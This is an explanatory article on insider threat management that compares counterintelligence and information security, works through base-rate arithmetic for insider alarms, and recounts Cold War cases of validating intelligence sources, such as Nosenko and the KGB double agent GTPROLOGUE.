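# Insider threat management in counterintelligence and information security

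## What an insider is, and the two professions that deal with one

An insider is a person or system that an organisation has given legitimate access to things it values, such as data, money, buildings or the people who work there. Payroll clerks are insiders, as are administrators who can read everyone's mail. Now that companies give credentials to software, insiders also include AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools instead of only answering questions. Insider threat management aims to limit the harm insiders can do with their access. Two professions have worked on it, separately for most of their history. Counterintelligence, the older one, studies hostile intelligence services and works to detect, block and exploit their operations. Information security protects data and computer systems, and its practitioners began dealing with insiders when secrets moved from filing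 cabinets onto networks.

An insider is defined by trust as well as access. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can teach people who deploy AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) define trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of someone else. An employer who hands over a key accepts that the holder could misuse it. The holder also learns the organisation's routines, including its security routines, and may have authority over colleagues who would otherwise object. On this account, insider risk is the security risk that comes from trusting people or machines. An organisation that trusted neither would have no insider risk, but it could not get any work done.

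### Definitions in use

People in the field agree about access. They disagree about whether "insider" is a description of someone's position or an accusation.

Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they count the intention to exploit one's access as enough. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the British government's technical authority for the subject, long used a similar definition, under which an insider was someone who exploited legitimate access for unauthorised purposes or meant to. In May 2023 it changed the definition to any person who has, or previously had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. An engineer who left ten years ago and remembers the layout of the plant is therefore still an insider. The new definition does not imply wrongdoing, and the NPSA uses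 a separate term, "insider threat", for an insider or group that intends to cause harm or is likely to.

NPSA said it made the change because a quick literature review had found that most definitions were based on access and left out malice, and because American partners had been moving the same way. It added that the old vocabulary used one word loosely for both the whole workforce and the few who turn against it. Martin and Mercer are unpersuaded. They point out that the new wording makes everyone an insider, and they keep the older sense, in which insiders are a small minority.

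The US definition comes from the National Insider Threat Task Force, the interagency body that develops federal insider threat policy. In the Department of Commerce's version, an insider is a person within an organisation who has access to information, facilities and other personnel, and the risk is that this person will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. This includes people who don't know they are doing damage. But the harm has to affect national security or the department's own resources, so the definition excludes a bookkeeper who steals from a grocery chain, whom NPSA's definition clearly covers.

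A manager who thinks of insiders as traitors will set up a programme to find a few bad people, while one who thinks of them as everybody with a login will also worry about mistakes. The second, neutral sense is more useful because it lets an employer discuss the access of loyal staff without insulting them. It needs a qualifier to single out people who intend harm, because NPSA's term "insider threat" also covers people who are merely likely to cause it. A hostile insider is one who knowingly uses access against the organisation.

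### One download, five explanations

Suppose an employee's account copies 4,000 personnel files at two in the morning. The log records the account, the time and the files, but at least five explanations fit that entry.

The employee may be hostile and selling the files. Some such insiders joined in good faith and turned hostile later, while others took the job to do damage. Martin and Mercer hold that insiders can do the most harm when a capable outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service or an organised crime group, has recruited and now directs them. That is plausible because such an outsider can train the insider, work patiently and specify what to take.

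An employee may also be careless, copying files to a home computer to meet a deadline and breaking a rule that everyone in the office ignores. Beebe and Chang (2019), in *Cybersecurity*, use the term nonmalicious insiders for people who knowingly break policy and believe that the organisation will be better off for it. WaterISAC's *UK National Protective Security Authority* (2026) summarises NPSA's newest guidance, which arranges cases along a "spectrum of intent" from unintentional to intentional. A spectrum fits careless insiders best, because no clear line separates an honest mistake from habitual carelessness.

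A manipulated employee does not know that anything is wrong. For example, a caller might claim to be from the payroll contractor and ask for files. Beebe and Chang call such an employee "unwitting" and cite industry findings that no insider is harder to defend against. Martin and Mercer's ranking does not contradict this, because it is based on how much harm insiders could do rather than how hard they are to defend against.

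The definitions fit coerced employees badly. An employee who copies information because someone has threatened a relative or holds compromising photographs knows exactly what the copying is for, but very much wants to stop. A test based on knowledge classes this person as hostile, along with an employee who sells information. Yet the loss might have been prevented if the employee could safely have told a colleague in the security office. Heavy penalties for any confessed breach discourage employees from confessing, which gives the blackmailer more leverage.

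Finally, an outsider may have stolen an employee's password and be using the account while the employee sleeps, in which case no insider has done anything. Beebe and Chang describe how an intruder usually gets a foothold through a duped user, then moves from machine to machine and gains greater privileges. This is possible because the network trusts authorised accounts. Beebe and Chang count machines as insiders by the same reasoning, since a device or program whose outputs other systems accept without checking holds a trusted position that an attacker can subvert.

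### Whose side, or which permission

A counterintelligence officer who saw that log entry would want to know who the employee works for. Ehrman (2024), in *What Are We Talking About Now, When We Talk About Counterintelligence?*, an essay drawing on long experience at the CIA, defines the discipline as the study of how foreign intelligence services are organised and behave, and the use of that knowledge. Catching spies is one of a dozen or more applications. The work is distinctive because the services being studied also study their opponents. Ehrman writes that the services that have beaten the CIA did so largely because they kept a core of long-serving officers on the American target. These officers knew the history of US operations against their countries, and they learned from studying American methods and the results of their own operations. Such opponents recruit people who already have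 access. They also send false volunteers, known as dangles, hoping the other side will recruit them, and run double agents, sources who appear to work for one service while another controls them. In 2009 Ehrman thought such operations were rarely worth the trouble, but after going through many cases since then, often with the CIA as the victim, he calls a well-run one devastating.

An information security specialist would start by asking whether the account had permission to copy the files. A computer system identifies the account making a request, checks what that account may do, and grants or refuses the request. The user's motives play no part in this, and for most purposes they should not, because nobody can assess the loyalty behind each of several million requests a day. This leaves the system weak against hostile insiders, who seldom have to break a rule. An employee who sells personnel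 files may well be the one whose job is to handle them. In practice the specialist assumes that authorised users are loyal, and computer scientists' formal models of access make the same assumption more precisely.

The two professions also define success differently. Most security teams want to remove any intruder they find. In NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026), former CIA analyst Emily Harding says that success in counterintelligence sometimes means tracing a network back to its source, dismantling it and perhaps trading the prisoners for something more valuable. Ehrman's model case is Ghost Stories, the operation against Russian intelligence officers living in the United States under false identities. Analysts who knew the Russian services helped plan the operation, which ran for more than a decade before anyone made an arrest.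 It ended in a swap for American and British sources held in Russia.

Both descriptions are tendencies, with large exceptions. Computer scientists were writing about deliberately subverted software and hardware in the 1970s, as Beebe and Chang recall, and those writers had an intelligent opponent in mind. Many networks now follow "zero trust" designs, which check each request even when the account is already inside the network. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* lists a zero trust strategy for the US intelligence agencies as an achievement. A disloyal user with a valid account can still pass such checks. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, pays more attention to the person. In its revised guide, described in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, it advises organisations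 to assess the risk that individual insiders pose and to work directly with those who seem to be moving towards causing harm.

Counterintelligence offices also spend much of their time managing permissions, through clearances and rules for handling documents. The patient expert on one hostile service is partly an ideal. Ehrman complains that the CIA leaves much of the daily work to people on short assignments, who move on before they know their subject, and he blames this for operational losses.

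### Executive Order 13587

The US government tried to bring the two professions together after 2010, when WikiLeaks began publishing classified documents that an army analyst, Chelsea Manning, had copied. The National Insider Threat Task Force says it was created because of that release. President Obama signed the founding order in October 2011. *Executive Order 13587* (2011), published in the Federal Register, begins with two aims that are in tension, giving authorised users around the world immediate access to classified information and sharing it securely. The order applies to every agency that operates or uses classified networks and to every user, including contractors. Each agency head had to name a responsible senior official, set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and report every year on how well the agency complied.

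Section 6 of the order created the task force to develop policies for "integrating security, counterintelligence, user audits and monitoring" inside agencies. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence chair it jointly, and its staff were to come from the FBI and the office of the National Counterintelligence Executive, so largely from counterintelligence. The order gave responsibility for technical safeguards to the Secretary of Defense and the director of the National Security Agency. It therefore joined the two professions inside each agency's programme but left them under separate management at the top. It also barred the new bodies from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

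Binding minimum standards followed in November 2012. According to Federal News Network's *Obama issues agencies new policies for combating insider threats* (2012), agencies had to monitor the use of classified networks, train staff, protect civil liberties and, most ambitiously, gather threat information and analyse it in one place. Central analysis lets someone read a download log next to a travel report. Even so, the public account of these programmes leans towards the information security way of thinking. ODNI's *Insider Threat* page stresses that they "target anomalous activities, not individuals". This is a sensible protection for employees, but it is quite different from the counterintelligence approach of asking whom a person works for.

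The arrangement still exists on paper in 2026. The counterintelligence executive's office is now the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). George Street directs the NCSC, which is still responsible for insider risk programmes. It leads the task force jointly with the FBI, and ODNI's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) Mission* page lists training for 2026.

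A former official told Defense One, in *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025), that a reorganisation had cut the counterintelligence centre's leadership from six senior posts to one acting director; only Congress can abolish the centre itself. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* reports that ODNI as a whole planned in 2025 to shrink from 2,000 people to about 1,300. More cuts came in June 2026 under ODNI's acting director, Bill Pulte, and a source told Holmes, Cohen and Lillis (2026), in *Firings now underway at Office of Director of National Intelligence, source says*, to expect the counterintelligence centre to be hit hard. By 28 July the announced reduction had reached 30%, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*. Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, has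 since asked some of those who left to return, according to NBC News reporting relayed in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). It is unclear how much of the loss fell on insider threat work.

Five people told NPR that counterintelligence squads in many of the FBI's 56 field offices have only 50% to 60% of their positions filled, because managers have moved staff to violent crime and immigration. An FBI spokesperson called this false and pointed to task forces of more than 1,500 people. Both the vacancies and the task force figure could be real, since the figure includes staff from partner agencies and local police. Ehrman notes that even before the cuts, in 2022, two of the centre's former heads conceded to the Senate that it was ineffective and that American counterintelligence remained fragmented.

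### Why most alarms are false

Whichever question an organisation asks, it ends up using tests, such as an interview, a background check or an alarm on unusual downloads. Nearly all insiders are loyal, which limits what any test can achieve.

A hypothetical organisation has 10,000 people, of whom 10 are hostile. Real employers do not know their own figure. The share of people who are hostile before any testing, here one in a thousand, is the base rate. The organisation gives everyone a test that catches 9 of the 10 hostile insiders and wrongly flags 5% of the loyal people. Each loyal person flagged is a false positive.

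| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Loyal | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All staff | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

A test that sounds excellent has flagged about 509 people, of whom 9 are hostile, so a person on the list is still more than 98% likely to be loyal. The test also missed one of the ten hostile insiders, who now has a passing result.

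Odds give the same result faster and show where it comes from. Before the test, the odds that a given employee is hostile are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The strength of the evidence is the number of times likelier a flag is for a hostile person than for a loyal one: 90% divided by 5%, which is 18. Multiply the two:

$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} = \frac{18}{999} \approx \frac{1}{55.5}$$

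Nine hostile people to about 500 loyal ones is a ratio of one to 55 or 56. The flag did carry information, because it multiplied the odds that a person was hostile by 18, but those odds were very low to begin with.

Lowering the false positive rate helps far more than improving detection. Cutting it from 5% to 0.5% would shrink the list to about 59 names, 9 of them hostile. If the test instead caught all ten hostile people but kept the 5% rate, the list would still hold roughly 510 names. Keeping the original test and giving the people it flags a second, equally accurate one would leave about 33 names, 8 of them hostile, provided that the two tests make errors for unrelated reasons. If both respond to nervousness, the same nervous people will fail both, and the second test will add almost nothing.

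The starting odds matter as much as the test. Suppose that a file has leaked, that 100 people could open it, and that one of them is responsible. The same flag then raises the probability of guilt from 1% to about 15%. Or suppose the employer is looking for carelessness, and 1,000 of the 10,000 are careless. The same test would flag 900 of them and 450 others, so two in three flags would be correct. A programme that covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly" can therefore report a respectable success rate while being nearly useless at finding spies.

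The figure of 18 also applies only to people who have not prepared for the test. If a hostile service coaches its recruits until the test catches only one in ten, the strength of a flag falls from 18 to 2. At one in twenty it falls to 1, which means hostile people fail as often as loyal ones. A service can also plant evidence against loyal staff, so that the test flags more of them. An engineer can measure a faulty smoke detector's error rate once and rely on it, but against the opponents Ehrman describes, the error rate depends partly on what they have learned about the test.

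## How intelligence services test whether their own sources are hostile

A source is someone an intelligence service has recruited to spy for it. Services trust their sources with money, secret means of communication and the identities of the officers who meet them, and sources' reports shape what a government believes about its opponents. Asset validation is the continuing effort to establish whether a source is genuine, is making things up for money, or is controlled by a hostile service. Mistakes can be lethal. In 2009 a Jordanian the CIA mistook for its own recruit blew himself up at a base in Afghanistan and killed seven of its officers and contractors, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*.

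In some countries during the Cold War, most, and possibly all, of the CIA's sources were really working for the other side, a far higher proportion than in an office where one employee in a thousand is hostile. An officer who had known this would have wanted very strong evidence before believing any source, but officers could only guess at the base rate when they judged each one.

### How a source comes under hostile control

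Begoum's *Observations on the Double Agent*, a 1962 CIA essay that the agency kept secret for three decades, describes how double agent cases start. Begoum was advising American officers who wanted to run such cases themselves, but the CIA could end up with a hostile source in the same ways.

Some sources go to the service they have been spying on, confess, and offer to work against their first employer. Begoum calls such a person a walk-in. Others are caught, and the service that catches them offers them work under an open or implied threat. Begoum doubts that many of them really change their loyalties. He says some change their attitude each time they cross a border, and he considers operations built on such people mostly a waste of time. The rest are dangles, who are false from the start. A dangle often hides a second means of communication, such as another system of secret writing, and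 uses the known channel only for messages that the service being deceived can safely read. A service can also work out which people in a third country its opponent would most like to recruit, recruit them first, and wait for the opponent to approach them.

For anyone testing a source, these beginnings differ mainly in when the source became hostile. A dangle is hostile from the start, so the beginning of the case deserves close study. A source who confessed or got caught has a real record of honest reporting, so an officer who validated him last spring can't assume he is still reliable this spring. Continuous testing comes first in Begoum's list of twenty rules for handling double agents.

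Begoum defines control as the ability of an officer and the officer's service to start, change or stop what a source does by using physical or psychological leverage, or by showing that they have it. Control comes in degrees, and complete physical control is rare outside wartime. An officer working abroad in peacetime usually has no police powers, and if he pushes a frightened double agent too hard, the agent may escape the pressure by telling the other side the truth. The other side also has some control, since it sets the agent's tasks. Begoum regards at least partial control of communications as essential, but even full control can fail. In the Second World War, some captured Soviet, British and German spies managed to signal to their own services that they were sending messages under duress.

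Before an officer takes on a candidate, Begoum wants judgements on four questions:

- Has he told you everything? The dangerous things to hide are earlier ties to an intelligence service and a second channel of communication. Begoum would check at once, with a polygraph, file searches and the investigation of leads, because "it is not possible to un-recruit a man".
- Does he have "stayability"? This is Begoum's word for lasting access to the target combined with the nerve to keep up a double life.
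- Does the adversary trust him? An officer can infer this from how the adversary treats him: the quality of his communications equipment, the seniority of the officer who handles him, the training he gets and the kind of thing he has to find out.
- Can you control his communications both ways? The adversary's end is the hard one, and it takes a lot of time, technical skill and manpower.

A bad answer to one or two of these questions does not rule a candidate out, but Begoum would then want something unusually good in the candidate's favor. He acknowledges that a first interview can settle little. Even a volunteer who hands over material that seems too sensitive for his service to give away may be either truthful or a provocation, and sometimes only his manner will suggest which.

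### What an officer can check

*The CIA's Counter-Intelligence Conundrum* (Dylan, Gioe and Goodman, 2020) points out that a service often starts checking a person's authenticity with what it already knows about them and can verify. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, lists six traditional methods. An officer can compare a source's reports with those of other sources, set tasks that double as tests, collect intelligence on the source, give him a polygraph, follow him, or recruit someone in the local security service who may know about him.

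Soviet-bloc services tested their sources in much the same way. The Interpreter's *Notes on Exposure of the Enemy's Set-Ups* (2018) summarises a top-secret Soviet textbook from 1971 that contains many worked cases. In one, East German intelligence was cultivating "Jack", a West German journalist in Paris. An officer asked him to look into three Germans living in a Scandinavian country, using the names as a tracer to see whether he would pass them to the other side. Jack came back with detailed information that matched what the East Germans already had, so his answers raised no suspicion. Some time later, the East German station in Bonn learned that the other side knew about the interest in these three people, and only Jack could have passed it on.

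In another case, a foreign ministry code clerk, "Mavr", had sold Cuban intelligence the Spanish foreign ministry's cipher, which looked like strong proof of his sincerity. The Cubans gave him a small suitcase to hand to a traveller who never turned up. He returned it with signs that he had started to open it, and the Cubans learned from a microphone hidden inside that he was working for the Americans. The Americans had apparently let him sell Spain's secrets to make him credible. These are teaching stories under cover names, and there is little reason for a textbook to include tests that caught nobody. The two tests that worked were alike in that neither Jack nor Mavr knew what the examiner was measuring.

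Tests like these need time with the source and some freedom to move around. CIA officers in Moscow had neither, and a face-to-face meeting there could last four to seven minutes at most. In an essay that Orleans quotes, Paul Redmond, a former chief of counterintelligence at the CIA, described the four kinds of evidence that remain in such places, each of which has a weakness.

A spy inside the opposing service may be able to find out whether that service controls a source. This is the best evidence, because the source under test has no hand in producing it. But the spy also has to be validated, and such spies can be scarce. By 1987 the CIA had lost most of its spies in Moscow. Valuable reporting also suggests that a source is genuine, because services hate giving away real secrets, though they can give away outdated ones or someone else's. Corroboration helps if the sources are independent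 of each other, since two sources directed by the same office will also agree. Officers also consider the circumstances of the case, especially how it began. To interpret these, an officer has to know how the opposing service has behaved in the past, and that service may find out what the officer knows.

### Nosenko, and Gerber's study

An officer who dwells on these weaknesses can end up believing nobody. Yuriy Nosenko, a middle-ranking KGB officer, first approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 and had five meetings there, according to the CIA's *The Bona Fides of Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko*. He defected to the United States in 1964. One faction in the agency decided the KGB had sent him to draw attention away from a mole, and the agency imprisoned him from 1964 to 1967, as a later CIA memo acknowledges. The Cipher Brief's book review *The Spy Who Knew Too Much* says investigators interviewed,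 interrogated, drugged, bullied and polygraphed him over more than ten years. The official verdict was that he was genuine. Heuer, a veteran CIA officer who had read the whole file, defends that verdict in *Nosenko* and says the quarrel seriously impaired the agency's operations against the Soviet Union.

Nosenko's accusers thought he failed the test of value. A March 1964 memo described the intelligence he produced as practically nil. Another internal CIA memo called such statements incorrect and added that nobody had consulted the three people in the clandestine service with the background to judge. By Heuer's count, quoted in The Washington Times (2007), Nosenko identified or gave leads to some 238 Americans of interest to the KGB.

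Those leads should have counted heavily in Nosenko's favour, but whether they did depended on how likely one thought a dangle was to bring them. People who believed that the KGB would give up almost anything to protect its mole expected good leads from a dangle as much as from a real defector. On that assumption, the strength of the evidence in the earlier odds calculation is 1, and nothing Nosenko could offer would have cleared him. A CIA study found that this kind of suspicion extended well beyond his case. In the 1960s, officers distrusted information from supposedly tainted sources even when they could have confirmed it, and this got in the way of recruiting new sources.

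The dispute over Nosenko continued after the verdict. In 2007 Tennent Bagley, a former CIA officer, published a book arguing that Nosenko was a false defector. Bagley could draw on a long record of real Soviet deceptions, which is good evidence that the KGB could have sent Nosenko but much weaker evidence that it did. The leads Nosenko gave are also hard to explain if the KGB sent him.

A hostile service can also encourage this kind of mistake deliberately. According to the Soviet textbook, Western services sent some plants so crude that the other side was bound to expose them, hoping it would then turn away real volunteers. The textbook then describes a case from 1968, in which the Czech embassy in France received three issues of a classified aviation journal and could find out nothing about the sender. A man later came to ask whether they had arrived, got an evasive answer and never returned.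 The Czechs never found out whether he was genuine.

In July 1971 Burton Gerber, a CIA officer, reviewed the sources and volunteers whom the agency's counterintelligence chief, James Angleton, had condemned as provocations while searching for a mole. Gerber concluded that most of them had probably been genuine. After Angleton's forced retirement in 1974, Orleans writes, the study became influential and helped make the Soviet division willing to recruit Russians again. Gerber also observed that in none of the cases he surveyed had the KGB used one of its own staff officers as a dangle, because it feared that the officer would really defect. This observation later caused trouble. Nothing in the public record suggests that Gerber thought the KGB would never do so, but his colleagues turned the observation into a rule of thumb, and FBI counterintelligence staff arrived at the same rule separately.

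The rule was based on little evidence. If most of the condemned volunteers were genuine, the study can't have contained many real dangles to generalise from. Suppose it contained ten, and the KGB used a staff officer in one dangle out of ten. The chance that none of the ten would be a staff officer is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the KGB could well have used staff officers occasionally without any appearing in the study.

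Redmond recalls that, after Angleton, officers refused to believe that their own sources could be fabricators or under hostile control, especially when a promotion was at stake. The introduction to a reprint of Heuer's article concedes that clearing Nosenko so convincingly eventually contributed to years of reluctance to suspect even Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the names of the agency's Soviet sources to the KGB in 1985.

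### GTPROLOGUE, 1987 to 1990

The KGB acted on Ames's information quickly, and by the end of 1986 it had arrested so many people that the CIA was likely to look for a traitor. The KGB needed the agency to settle on another explanation, and one it offered was that its surveillance in Moscow had become almost unbeatable and American tradecraft was poor. Aleksandr Zhomov, whom the CIA code-named GTPROLOGUE, delivered this story. The classified files remain closed, and Orleans reconstructs the case from public accounts, many by former CIA officers.

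Zhomov, 32, had spent ten years in the KGB and supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. One night in May 1987 he approached Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief, in the last car of the overnight train to Leningrad. As proof, he handed Downing an envelope containing a long note and recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife. In the note, Zhomov described his job accurately but did not give his name. He said he was sick of the Soviet system, his marriage was failing, and he wanted to get to America. He also dictated how they would communicate. On Friday nights Downing was to park at one of several restaurants or cinemas and leave the car unlocked. Zhomov would pretend to search Downing's briefcase and leave documents in it.

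The communications plan suited a man whose job was to watch Downing. It also meant that the CIA could never question him in person and that he alone chose when to make contact. The KGB's own foreign intelligence branch would have immediately suspected a volunteer who arrived with a complete communications plan.

In June 1987 Zhomov warned that the KGB was about to send a series of dangles to keep the Moscow station busy. They began to appear in July and matched his descriptions. He also handed over a complete and accurate list of the CIA sources the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986, with what had happened to each. All this information was true, did the KGB a little harm, and fitted what a man in his position would know. The only false part was the explanation that came with the list, that good surveillance had caught all the sources.

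And he was a staff officer. By the informal rule, that alone went a long way towards clearing him. In terms of odds, the strength of this piece of evidence is

$$\frac{P(\text{staff officer} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{staff officer} \mid \text{dangle})}$$

Suppose that 30% of genuine KGB volunteers are staff officers, compared with 1% of dangles. The likelihood ratio is 30, so a CIA officer who began with even odds should now be about 97% sure that a volunteer who is a staff officer is genuine. If the KGB learns that the CIA reasons this way and starts using staff officers in 30% of its dangles, the ratio falls to 1 and the CIA officer is back at 50%. At 60%, being a staff officer counts against the volunteer, and the CIA officer should be only one-third sure of him. The volunteer is the same in each case, and the CIA could not see how often the KGB used staff officers as dangles.

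Orleans thinks Ames probably told the KGB about the rule, although no document proves it. Ames certainly told the KGB which of its earlier dangles the CIA had spotted, and he later coached it on running better ones. CIA officers also relied on the KGB's extreme reluctance to release true information, and the KGB broke that habit too.

Few people at the CIA accepted GTPROLOGUE without suspicion. Gerber, who now ran the Soviet division, and his deputy, Redmond, were suspicious from the start. They took him on, reasoning that a genuine volunteer would be very valuable, while a false one would at least reveal what the KGB wanted them to believe. This was sensible, but protecting him became a growing burden. The station had to pretend to believe the dangles he had warned it about, and running them soon took up most of its officers' time. At one point, clumsy KGB work completely exposed two of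 these dangles. The station seems to have attributed this to the KGB's usual sloppiness, which was hard to reconcile with GTPROLOGUE's account of a KGB performing at its best.

After the first summer, GTPROLOGUE never supplied anything that would certainly hurt the KGB. Counterintelligence officers drafted questions that a real insider could answer and a controlled one would have to dodge. Some of their managers resisted sending them, fearing the questions would "make him mad". When hard questions were sent, he gave vague or improbable answers, or said he was saving his best material until he was safely out of Russia. Yet he never asked when he would leave. In November 1989, a former KGB officer named Sergey Papushin defected, recognised GTPROLOGUE from a photograph, and described him as a happily married man who doted on his daughter.

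Orleans cautions that a sign like this can also appear in a genuine case. Frightened people are evasive, and a colleague may be wrong about a marriage. By April 1990, after nearly three years of evidence, the five people at headquarters who knew about the case were holding a straw poll after every exchange with him, and a majority called him genuine only about half the time.

An offer to smuggle GTPROLOGUE out of the country settled the question. The CIA asked for passport photographs, which he supplied, and left him an altered American passport. He was to travel to Estonia on 10 July 1990 and take the ferry to Helsinki, but he didn't arrive. Some days later, a man on the Leningrad train slipped a note to the wife of Downing's successor. The writer angrily complained that the false identity was too dangerous to use and said he would have to lie low. In Leningrad, the couple noticed GTPROLOGUE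 working openly in the team following them. The CIA concluded that the KGB had controlled him all along.

The missed ferry did not by itself prove that the source was hostile, since a genuine source might also have lost his nerve over a forged passport. But it was a much better test than the earlier ones. The staff officer test had been easy to beat once the KGB knew the rule. The KGB also knew exactly what the CIA was testing with the ferry, but to pass, it would have had to let a real officer with ten years of its secrets board a boat to the West, which is what it had always feared about dangling staff officers.

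Zhomov's later career leaves little doubt that he was working for the KGB. He rose to run the department of the Russian security service that works against Americans. Through him, the KGB learned a CIA escape route and how the agency worked in Moscow. The Washington Free Beacon reports an estimate that the KGB also got $1 million of the CIA's money; Orleans accepts that the CIA paid Zhomov well but finds that figure unproven. There is no evidence that the CIA came to prefer the surveillance story to the idea of a traitor, so the story may have gained the KGB only some time. In 1989 the CIA also apparently discarded the reports of a genuine Russian volunteer, Sergey Fedorenko, because GTPROLOGUE's information about dangles made him look like one.

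### Cuba, East Germany and wartime Britain

The KGB took unusual trouble over one man, GTPROLOGUE, but two smaller services, those of Cuba and East Germany, ran double agents against the CIA on a larger scale. Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected to the CIA in 1987 and told it that some four dozen of its Cuban recruits had been working for Havana. Later that year, Cuban state television broadcast a documentary about 27 of them and showed their CIA communications and photographic gear. Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, says that every CIA recruit in East Germany was a double agent. He puts the total number of double agents for Cuba, East Germany, and the Soviet Union and Russia at nearly 100.

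The Cuban number, four dozen, is reasonably firm. Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012), reporting on a book by a veteran CIA analyst, gives that number over almost three decades. The Washington Free Beacon gives the same number over 40 years, but that period cannot be right, because the revolution took power in 1959 and the defector spoke only 28 years later, in 1987.

The claim that every CIA source in East Germany was under hostile control rests heavily on memoirs from the East German side. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, wrote that by the late 1980s every CIA source in the country had either been false from the start or been turned later. Two officers of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, made the slightly different claim that they had detected every CIA operation on their territory. Wolf and the Stasi, however, could count only the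 sources they knew about. Still, senior Americans concede the main point. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said that double agents had duped the agency in both countries, and Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the fiasco had lasted more than 20 years.

Fischer has a grievance against the CIA, which he sued in 1996, saying that it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of the Ames case. He also sees double agents where most specialists do not. In a letter to The Washington Times, Fischer (2015) called Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet engineer whom the CIA counts among its best Cold War sources, a figment of the KGB's creation. His figures for Cuba and East Germany stand because other people support them. He also reports that the CIA defended these recruitments by saying that even controlled sources had supplied some good intelligence. That is no doubt true, because any competent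 hostile service would have made sure they did.

Agreement between sources is not evidence that they are loyal if the enemy controls all of them. In the Second World War operation known as Double-Cross, MI5, the British security service, caught or took over practically all the German spies in Britain and had a number of them send home reports that British officials had approved. German intelligence officers compared the reports and found them consistent. Their favourite source, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol, whom the British called Garbo, claimed to run a network of more than two dozen people, all of them fictitious. MI5 let him warn the Germans of the Normandy landings a few hours too late for the warning to matter. Days later he told them that the landings were a diversion, and they awarded him the Iron Cross. The British were also reading German intelligence's coded messages, so they could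 see which lies the Germans believed.

### Keeping a source the service knows to be false

A service that discovers a source is working for the other side has good reasons to say nothing. The first reason Begoum gives is humanitarian. If the opponent arrested the source in its own territory and turned him, breaking off contact may get him killed. Continuing the contact may also reveal how the opponent runs its double agents, what true material it will give up to support them and how high in its hierarchy that material comes from. It also ties up the opponent's staff and can distract attention from other operations. Begoum compares it to playing poker with a professional who has marked the cards but doesn't know that you can read the marks.

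Identifying a suspect source helps the people who use its reporting only if they are told. In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, issued in October 1995, CIA Director John Deutch admitted that people who received some of the agency's most sensitive reporting had never learned that it came from sources the CIA knew or suspected were under KGB control (Deutch, 1995). He called this the most troubling finding.

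Los Angeles Times' *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports* (1995) stated that the CIA had distributed 95 suspect reports between 1986 and 1994, 35 from known double agents and the rest from sources it had doubts about. CIA rules allowed officers to pass on such reports as long as they clearly labeled them as suspect. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that 11 reports had gone to presidents. A month later CIA Director John Deutch put the number at three, according to Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames* (1995), though the two men may have been counting different things. In its January 1997 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee said the CIA seemed to have done little to check whether its Soviet and Russian sources were truthful, even after the Soviets had executed several of those whom Ames betrayed. The committee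 also said that the CIA's operations directorate, which had been suspicious since 1986, had either failed to tell its readers about its suspicions or misinformed them.

The extent of the harm is disputed. Specter first said that disinformation about Soviet weapons had led the United States to waste billions of dollars, but he later became more guarded. Larry Combest, his counterpart in the House, replied that there was no evidence of bogus information. He believed the KGB had passed genuine material to build up its double agents. Deutch said the reports had the potential to influence weapons programmes costing billions, but that where he could measure an effect it was "only on the margin". In preliminary studies, the State and Defense Departments found no significant effect on any policy, doctrine or budget.

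The evidence favours the smaller estimate, because weapons programmes take many years and draw on many kinds of intelligence, and 95 reports are not a lot. However, the departments that cleared the decisions had made those decisions themselves, and Specter and his vice chairman objected that the CIA had not fully reviewed every report. Combest's argument also proves less than he wanted, because true facts can mislead if an opponent selects them, as the accurate list of arrested sources was meant to do. A reader who doesn't know who selected the facts has no reason to wonder what is missing.

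Under Deutch's remedies, promotion would depend less on how many sources an officer recruited and more on how good those sources were. Analysts and counterintelligence officers would help validate a source from the start of a case, and a panel outside the operations directorate would oversee what readers of reports were told about sensitive sources. The CIA already had a formal validation procedure. It had begun developing the procedure in 1987, the year Zhomov boarded Downing's train, and Orleans dates its introduction in the operations directorate to 1991. The CIA still sent out reports without the proper warnings until 1994.

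## What computer security assumes about authorised users

Asset validation treats a source's loyalty as something an officer has to keep testing. Most computer systems have no comparable test.

Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* describes how computer systems usually control access. Software called the guard handles each request to use something worth protecting, such as a file or a bank balance. It first establishes which person, program or machine sent the request, usually from a password or a smart card (authentication). It then checks whether that sender may do what the request asks to that particular file or balance (authorisation). Finally, it records its decision so that someone can later work out what happened (auditing). Of the three steps, only auditing is likely to expose a hostile insider, and only afterwards, if somebody reads the record.

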